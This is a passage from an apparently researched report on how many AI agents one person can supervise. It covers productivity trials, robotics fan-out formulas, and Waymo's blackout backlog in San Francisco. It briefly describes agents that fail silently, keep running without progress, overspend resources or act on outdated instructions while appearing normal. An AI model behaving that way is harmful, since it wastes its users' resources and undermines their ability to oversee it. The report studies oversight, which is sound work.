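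Dhanorkar and colleagues did not time any of this work. Their interviews are good evidence of which activities to count, but time estimates have to come from other sources.

### Trials that timed the work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each of 246 tasks. Most developers used Anthropic's early-2025 models and Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

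The developers logged the minutes they spent on each task, and the researchers labelled screen recordings to see where the time went. When AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The 9% is only a rough guide to recovery time, since it includes reading output that needed no fixes and leaves out debugging, which the researchers labelled separately.

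Lijo gets a more direct measure from the same data. After another programmer had reviewed the finished work, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on corrections if AI had been allowed and 9.7 minutes if it had not. The five-minute difference is plausible but could easily be due to chance. The slowdown is also uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. One cautious method gives a range from no effect to 42% more time, and the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

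The developers' expertise made it hard for AI to save them time. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Someone who already knows where a problem is can fix it quickly, so delegating the fix saves time only if briefing the AI and then reviewing and repairing its work take even less time. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew better, and they warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

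In a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) tested newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speedup of 20%. The logged times are also less reliable because some developers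 did other work while their agents ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Still, the two trials together suggest that by late 2025 agents were saving many experienced developers time, even after counting the time spent dealing with failures.

Other experiments found clearer gains. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, programmers finished a small, self-contained task in 56% less time. In a writing experiment included in Lijo's review, people with AI took 40% less time and received 18% higher grades. In the study that included the consultants' badly chosen problem, those using GPT-4 on more suitable tasks were 25% faster and did better work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites average gains of 14–15% in customer support and 26% in developers' output.

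These results are strong evidence that AI can save time, even counting the time people spend checking and correcting its work. But most of them concern chatbots and code suggestions, where a person sees the mistake before it has any effect, so they are weaker evidence about agents that have already changed files or accounts. Becker and colleagues also point out that output counts can rise without more getting done, because AI can lead people to write longer code or divide their work into smaller pieces.

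In a separate analysis of agents in ordinary use, METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff actually spent gave a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13. METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

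### What workers report

Surveys cover far more people than trials do, but they ask respondents to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. People are bad at this and can err in either direction. METR's first group of developers thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down. The programmers in the Copilot trial estimated their gain at about 35%, but the measured gain was 56%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

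The most widely quoted figure on rework comes from Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software. The company announced in January that workers lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to fixing low-quality output. The full report, *Beyond Productivity*, gives the figure as 37%. It draws on an online survey of 3,200 people in November 2025, half of them directors or above, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Respondents estimated how many hours a week AI saved them, and how many they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output "received from others". Workday then divided the total hours lost by the total hours saved.

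The hours saved therefore come from a person's own use of AI, while the hours lost come from other people's. The losses exclude time people spent fixing their own AI output. Some respondents may have subtracted that time before estimating their savings, but the survey had no question about this. So the 37% is better evidence of the time colleagues lose when somebody passes on work without checking it properly. It is not the share of their savings that people lose to their own repairs.

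Even taken at face value, the figure means that people keep more than six of every ten hours AI saves. The report also claims that only 14% of employees "consistently achieve net-positive outcomes." That group appears to include only employees who save a lot of time and spend little time on fixes, and people outside it can still save time overall. The survey covered workplace AI in general, so its results can't distinguish time spent fixing a badly written slide from time spent dealing with an agent's unwanted action.

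*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a study of coding-agent users, deals more directly with recovery from agent failures. Of 67 people who described how they had lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output, 21% prompting and steering, 18% checking, and 24% practical problems such as setup and outages. These are shares of respondents, not of lost time, so checking could take more time than its 18% suggests.

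Many of these users gave agents work in unfamiliar code, or jobs they would otherwise have put off. The time formula is a poor test of such delegation. If nobody would have done the task by hand, the briefing, review and repair are all extra work, and delegating makes sense only if the result is worth that work. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about value as well as speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR could check the public work of two people who had reported very large gains, and concluded that both had overstated them.

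Developers also report that the remaining work has shifted towards review. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and 69% felt they spent less time overall on six development tasks. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of the six tasks for which the average answer showed no reduction. One participant described spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable, while another had become less cautious and checked fewer facts than six months before.

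### Mental effort

Recovery also takes attention and causes stress, which a count of minutes does not measure. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports the consulting firm's survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. "Brain fry" is its name for mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI too much. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

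In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Fortune's example of high-oversight work is reading and interpreting a chatbot's text, and its example of low-oversight work is an agent completing administrative tasks. The survey is therefore evidence that checking is tiring, but not that agents are more tiring than chatbots. It also can't show that oversight causes the fatigue, since people in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired anyway.

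In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of technical users of coding agents said agents had lowered their cognitive load, and 31% said agents had raised it. People may differ partly because some feel more responsible for the result. An interviewee in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) checked the output line by line because they were accountable for it. They also felt pressure to do more work because AI made more work possible, so they did not get to rest in the time AI saved.

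A repair that takes several short attempts may be more tiring than an uninterrupted one of the same length. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes engineers who had to keep rewriting their prompts because the AI's answers to complex requests were too general or inconsistent. Each time, they had to switch attention again and judge another plausible answer.

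## How many agents can one person look after?

While an agent works, its user can do something else, and many people now use that time to start another agent. Each extra agent adds output, but it also adds work that the user has to explain, check and sometimes repair. More than twenty years ago, robotics researchers worked out a formula for how many robots one operator could control.

### The fan-out formula

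Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks. The operator points it in a direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle and stops. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave the robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, which for this robot means until it stops. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going properly again. One robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's attention:

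interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. If each robot takes a fifth of the operator's attention, the operator can handle five, so fan-out is 1 divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The same calculation works for a coding agent. If it can run unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time, fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. The person spends 5 minutes with each agent in turn and gets back to the first one just as its 20 minutes run out. A car has almost no neglect time, so a driver's fan-out is about 1.

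Olsen and Wood (2004) point out in *Fan-out* that a car keeps moving while the driver steers it, whereas a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. A coding agent that has stopped to wait for an answer is more like the factory robot. In the example, the person is looking after five agents, but only four are working at any moment.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. In each of three competitions, eight people raced to find 10 targets. They had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average.

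| Type of robot | Maze with 35% obstacles | Maze with 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

More capable robots greatly increased fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once. An easier maze also increased it a lot, while a display that forced people to scroll lowered it. So fan-out depends on the job and the interface as well as on the robot. A developer who can manage five agents on small bug fixes may manage only two on a redesign.

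A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. When Olsen and Wood cut the speed of the simplest robot to a third, measured fan-out rose from 0.89 to 2.54, because a slow robot takes longer to run into something. A faster coding model may lower fan-out by giving its user less time between interruptions, even though more work gets finished.

### Why the formula gives an upper bound

In the example, a fan-out of 5 is possible only if the person is busy every minute of the day, the agents need help in perfect rotation, and the person notices immediately when each one does. Any departure from this lowers the number of agents the person can keep working well.

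Interaction time also grows as people take on more agents, though the formula treats it as fixed. Olsen and Wood break it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do about it, and giving the command. Choosing and remembering get harder with every robot added. In one test, people kept an average of 4.4 bouncing robots going when the robots were slow and 1.6 when they were fast. The researchers estimated that each interaction took about 40% more effort with the larger number of robots. If interaction time for the coding agents rose by the same proportion, from 5 minutes to 7, fan-out would drop from 5 to just under 4.

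### Time spent waiting for the person

A robot or agent that needs help often has to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide the waiting into two main parts. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, so a queue forms. Or the operator may have lost situation awareness and not know that the vehicle needs anything. They add both delays to the interaction time:

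fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each coding agent waits an average of 5 minutes for attention, fan-out falls from 5 to 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3.

To measure how long such waits last, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did a calm half-hour session with seven such events and a busy one with 13.

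The researchers also gave the operators different amounts of help. One group had a table of times, and a second had a timeline. A third group had a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, an arrangement known as management by exception.

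Failing to notice a problem caused far more delay than queueing did, with average waits of 264 seconds and 35 seconds respectively. When Cummings and Mitchell included these waits, predicted capacity in the busy sessions fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the kind of help. The 36% drop was for management by exception, which should have left operators with the least to do, but they still had to replan routes as well as handle vetoes.

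The group that received recommendations had particular trouble. The recommendations were meant to reduce workload, but when people in this group had no urgent task, they became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods the computer had predicted and lost track of what the drones were currently doing. Long queues then built up late in the session.

Only three people used each kind of help, so the percentages are uncertain. They are also changes in the formula's predictions. Everyone had four drones throughout, so the experiment did not test how many a person could handle. It gives better evidence that unnoticed problems matter than it does for any particular limit on drones per person.

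The revised formula is also stricter than some software work requires. It counts an agent's waiting as if it used up the person's time. That makes sense for a drone, which may fly into danger while it waits, and perhaps for a robotaxi stopped in traffic. A coding agent that pauses to ask a question usually loses only time. In the example, five agents that each wait 5 minutes still complete 10 rounds of work an hour, compared with about seven for three agents that never wait. A user who cares mainly about output may reasonably run more agents than the formula allows, but running fewer is safer if the agents can do damage while nobody is looking.

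### Leaving some time free

Utilisation is the share of working time an overseer spends on agents. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once utilisation passed 70%. Each agent in the example takes up 20% of the person's time, so three agents bring utilisation to 60% and four bring it to 80%. The 70% limit therefore allows three agents, the same number given by the formula with waiting times.

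These two corrections should not both be applied in full, because they partly cover the same problem. Free time shortens the waits in both cases, since it lets an overseer respond when two agents need help at once and check for agents that have stalled.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, studied several operators working together and found evidence from simulations that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. But Cummings and Mitchell note that people also lose situation awareness when they are bored, so too little work can do harm as well.

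The 70% figure is a rule of thumb that predates today's agents. A developer who can leave a paused agent until after lunch may be able to work closer to the limit than someone controlling drones. But many developers also have work of their own, which the fan-out formula doesn't include. If the person in the example wants to keep half the day for other things, they can look after at most two agents.

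### How long people think they can look away

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without any people. They put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran. These times were much longer than the times people actually left the robots alone. Video recordings showed two reasons for the difference. People saw dead ends coming and turned the robots early, and they often gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones.

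Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore split neglect time into two measures, how long a robot can operate by itself and how long its supervisor believes it can. The robot's real ability sets the upper bound on fan-out. The further the supervisor's estimate is from that ability, the further actual fan-out falls below the bound. In their experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and their new model was more accurate. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a different test setting.

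Users waste capacity when they underestimate or overestimate how long agents can run unattended. Suppose the coding agents can run for 20 minutes but their user checks on each one after 10, and the check still takes 5 minutes. Fan-out is then 10 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3. If the user instead believes the agents can run for 40 minutes, each agent works for 20 minutes and then sits idle for another 20 until the user checks on it. With five agents, only about two would be working at any moment, instead of four.

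Good estimates are hard to make for software agents. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time, and 11 had switched to other work while they waited. One person said they missed the end of a run "all the time", even when looking out for it.

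An average neglect time of 20 minutes is not much use to someone whose agents may need them after one minute or after sixty. The robots in the maze needed attention at fairly regular intervals, but a user who knows the average for their agents may still check at the wrong time on most runs.

### What happens with coding agents

Developers who run agents in parallel seem to settle on only a few at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organisation, Microsoft Research. Eight said they usually worked with three sessions at once, and most worked with two to four. The most each had run at once was generally between three and eight, although one described handing small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

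These people were chosen for their experience with parallel agents, so they are not typical users. According to *agentic ai turns work into delegation*, a summary of data on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, about 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations did not run more than one session at a time. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once during the week studied.

The usual three sessions match the result of the worked example but do not confirm it, because the times in that example are invented and Long and colleagues did not measure neglect or interaction time. The interviews, however, support the explanation for the limit. Developers described coming back to a session and finding it stuck on a question, which is the unnoticed delay that Cummings and Mitchell measured. One could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. Another said that after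 running separate features side by side for a while, the brain was "fried quickly". Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports similar complaints from heavy users.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool meant to reduce this load. It suggests which tasks can safely run at the same time and keeps a summary of what each agent has done. A dashboard shows which agents have finished, stalled or asked a question. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to parallel coding, each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

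| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Successfully redirected agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

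Throughput rose by 63%, but the peak number of agents rose by only about 41%, so the extra agents probably don't explain the whole gain. Participants reported being much better at noticing when an agent needed them, so shorter waits may explain the rest. Better planning could also explain it, because the tool warned people about tasks that would interfere with each other. The experiment tested everything together, so it can't separate these two explanations.

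The last two rows show no statistically significant improvement. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a small real gain, but the contrast with the other ratings is large. Participants knew when to step in but did not feel much better at stepping in. In terms of Olsen and Wood's four parts of interaction time, the dashboard helped people choose an agent and remember its task, but did little to help them work out what was wrong.

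The tool may have made that harder for some participants. Two said that checking on each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing. Another described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". This resembles the loss of working knowledge that Bainbridge saw in plant operators, though the evidence here is a few people's comments after 20 minutes' work.

The researchers also measured the 63% gain before anyone had properly reviewed the finished tasks. They checked that the code contained the changes participants reported, but participants did not have to review or merge it. If participants had spent five minutes reviewing each finished task, the gain would have shrunk to about 20%. Recovering from any mistakes found in the review would shrink it further, unless the tool also made mistakes rarer.

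### Where the robot model fits badly

The simulated robots stopped moving when they were stuck, so everyone could see that their neglect time was over. A software agent may fail and keep running. Olsen and Goodrich recognised a version of this problem in robots. A robot heading into a dead end can approach its target at full speed and look effective until it has to turn back. Many of the agents in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data kept running without making progress, and a further 9.1% of the reported failures involved agents that used more time, money or computing than their users expected. One agent called a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have done. On a dashboard, such an agent would appear to be working normally.

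When failures are silent, the person has to review every result, and that review counts as interaction time. In the example, ten minutes of review after each run would raise interaction time from 5 minutes to 15 and reduce fan-out from 5 to 2.3. Someone who skips the review can keep running five agents and will probably feel more productive, but the missed failures will turn up later.

A person cannot read a coding agent's output as fast as the agent writes it. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents generate between 34 and 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. Anyone who supervises several agents therefore leaves most of the agents' output unread, and the number of agents one person can look after depends heavily on how much of that output the person can safely ignore.

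This also limits the benefit of longer autonomous runs, which Anthropic has observed in Claude Code. A longer run usually leaves more to check. An agent that works for 60 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention has the same fan-out as one that works for 20 minutes and needs 5. Longer runs raise fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than running time.

The formula also assumes that the robots do not affect each other. Cummings and Mitchell's four drones were independent and identical, whereas coding agents often work on the same program. Of the 16 developers in the ParallelPilot experiment, 14 had already seen agents make overlapping or conflicting edits. One of the earlier interviewees had found that reconciling such edits took longer than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another. Most interviewees tried to avoid conflicts by giving agents separate files or parts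 of the code.

Sometimes one agent needs another's result before it can start, and an extra agent then has nothing useful to do. Olsen and Wood saw something similar when all their robots started in one corner of the maze and got in each other's way. Dependence between agents also makes recovery more work. If one agent breaks a function that three others are building on, the person may have to repair four pieces of work.

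A person can look after more agents by instructing them in groups. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that operators had to do this to supervise large numbers of robots, but that it made individual robots harder to monitor and direct. A developer who has one coding agent manage several others probably faces the same tradeoff, and may find it harder to trace a mistake to its source.

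Unlike the robots, software agents can often do something useful while they wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks information can ask the person for it, search old records for it, or work on parts of the task that do not need it. If a search succeeds before the person replies, the agent withdraws its question.

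In this model, an agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so scoring each one separately does not always give the right order. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

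The robot formula leaves out this kind of gain because it takes the operator's need to help as given. Better timing could let one person look after more agents even if the agents were no more reliable. But Wang and colleagues assume that whatever an agent finds in the records is correct. If an agent withdrew its question and acted on an outdated instruction it found there, its user would avoid an interruption but have a silent failure to find.

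## What happens when many agents need help at once?

The fan-out formula applies to ordinary hours, when agents need attention at different times. Sometimes a single event stops many of them within minutes, and a team that usually has time to spare falls far behind. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### How remote assistance works

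Robotaxi companies employ people who advise the cars from a distance, a service called remote assistance. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes how its service works. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of assistants. The system picks a free assistant trained for that type of request, who might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software does the driving throughout and can reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then takes the next request, which can come from any car in the fleet.

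Escalation means passing a decision or a failure from an agent to a person. Waymo's cars escalate, so nobody at Waymo has to watch them continuously, but a car has to detect when it needs help, and somebody has to answer in time.

As a last resort, Tesla's remote assistants can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward J. Markey that its trucks pull over safely if nobody responds. All the companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

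In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, far more than the four drones per person in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. But not every vehicle is on the road at once, and the cars need little help. Waymo wrote that the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests for help before an assistant replies. A slow answer therefore usually does no harm on a normal day.

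### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post about the blackout, says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

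Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some traffic signals were dark by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and the assistants fell behind. Cars that had requested confirmation waited for an answer, some of them at junctions, where they added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

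The stalled cars were already blocking emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance, dispatched at 5:14 p.m., that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo had blocked its way. A fire engine heading to a burning building found another Waymo stopped across Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

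The hotline also had a backlog. Dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening, spending a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, including 53 minutes on one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually bypassed the queue by texting Waymo's co-chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Much of the recovery work fell on people who had never agreed to oversee Waymo's cars, including dispatchers who were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

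Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, but as The Voice of San Francisco explains, some cars stopped more than once. The 1,593 also includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates how many stops the backlog caused.

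More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The city counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve the car. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its roadside crews or tow trucks and two by first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFMTA found at least four cases in which first responders had moved a car, and believes busy staff did not record others.

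The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. More than three-quarters of those crossings would have involved no stop of two minutes or longer, even if all 1,593 such stops had been at dark signals. But a single stationary car could hold up everyone behind it. SFMTA recorded seven incidents in which Waymos blocked public transport, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

### Was the backlog really the cause?

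Waymo blames the number of requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different explanation, that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. A general loss of contact is hard to reconcile with the surge in requests, since disconnected cars cannot send any, though some cars may have lost their connection in some areas.

Soon after the event, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may also have rejected the assistants' advice, or that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests made the delays worse. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering requests in the order they arrive can waste time, because the car that asked first may be unable to move until someone helps the car in front of it.

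Waymo's timeline and the city's records agree well enough to make the backlog the most likely main cause of the evening's stalls. But it cannot explain the Waymo that was blocking the street when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. The firefighters had to move it. SFMTA also warned that its records do not cleanly separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout.

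Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. Waymo told the hearing it had wanted to get passengers to their destinations. Its early decision to continue is understandable because the first hours were quiet, but it took almost an hour to suspend service after the surge began. The suspension did not bring immediate relief, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., probably in part because the cars still had to get through the same dark junctions to reach a depot.

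### How a backlog builds

Waymo has not published its request rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. If 40 requests normally arrive each minute, the assistants are busy less than 30% of the time.

A blackout then raises the rate to 300 a minute for ten minutes. Each minute, 160 more requests arrive than the assistants can clear, so 1,600 are waiting by the end. A car that joins the queue at that point waits more than 11 minutes. When the rate drops back to 40, the assistants reduce the backlog by 100 a minute and clear it in another 16 minutes, so the delays last 26 minutes in total.

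| Change to the example | Requests waiting after the surge | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 16 minutes |
| Each answer takes 45 seconds | About 2,070 | About 39 minutes |
| The surge ends after three minutes | 480 | About 5 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 200 | Under 1 minute |
| Half as many requests during the surge | 100 | 1 minute |

Slightly slower answers do a lot of harm because they make the queue grow faster and then shrink more slowly. A blackout may slow the assistants down just as requests increase, because a chaotic, unlit junction probably takes longer to judge than an ordinary one.

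The example is too simple in two ways. A waiting car probably has only one question outstanding, so the real queue would be shorter, and the 829 cars in San Francisco could hardly have produced one of 1,600. The example also assumes that requests fall back to normal on schedule, but stalled cars block other cars, which may then need help too. If the rate had fallen only to 120 a minute, the 1,600 requests would have taken 80 minutes to clear.

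### Why average demand is a poor guide

Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, and uses these records and its forecasts of trips and mileage to set staffing. This works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van in one place and a fallen branch miles away, because such events average out over a large fleet. If independent requests average 40 a minute, the number in any given minute will usually be between about 27 and 53, so a staff that can clear 140 a minute will almost never fall behind.

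Averaging also makes large fleets seem easier to support. With four times as many cars, independent requests would average 160 a minute and usually stay between about 135 and 185, a proportionally much narrower range. The company could therefore keep a smaller safety margin per car. But a blackout that affects the whole fleet would stop four times as many cars at once, and the smaller margin would make the backlog worse.

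When many agents fail for the same reason, their requests for help arrive together, so records of ordinary days are little help in estimating how large a surge could be. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Sharing assistants between cities helps during a local blackout, because cars in other cities, such as Phoenix, still need only their usual amount of help. It helps much less when the fault is in software that every car runs.

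### Sending fewer requests or adding more people

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests by letting one message to the fleet replace hundreds of separate answers to essentially the same question. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information when they reach a dark signal. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

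The drawback is that the cars lose a safety check. The 7,000 crossings are only partly reassuring, because they may include cars that crossed after an assistant confirmed it was safe. But assistants also make mistakes, as the school bus case shows, and a car waiting in the middle of a junction is also dangerous. During a widespread blackout, it is probably better to rely on the car's judgement, provided Waymo has tested how the cars behave without confirmation.

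Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, ending the surge after three minutes leaves less than a third of the original backlog. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can offer fewer rides, bring in more assistants or move work to another centre. Offering fewer rides helps even before the company knows what has gone wrong.

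Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but could not say how many people this involved. SFCTA reports that Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study described earlier, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Paying people to wait for rare events is expensive, so a company has good reason to reduce requests first. But extra staff can help with problems that a blackout message doesn't cover, including ones nobody predicted, as long as the cars can still reach them.

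### Later incidents

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who read on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to leave cars that had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road.

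Police blamed a "system malfunction". The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers. Baidu had not published a cause when it resumed limited service in Wuhan in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the connection did fail, extra remote assistants could not have helped, because the cars had no way to reach them. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June would require cars to handle such situations themselves when remote assistance fails.

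On 4 July, around a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some sat in traffic for so long that their batteries ran out, and that roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them. Remote advice can't move a car with a flat battery, so the recovery of those cars was limited by how many people could reach them.

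Flooding caused the next stoppage in the city, so preparing the fleet for one shared cause evidently does not prepare it for another. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking flooded streets in November before Waymo paused its service. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May, after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

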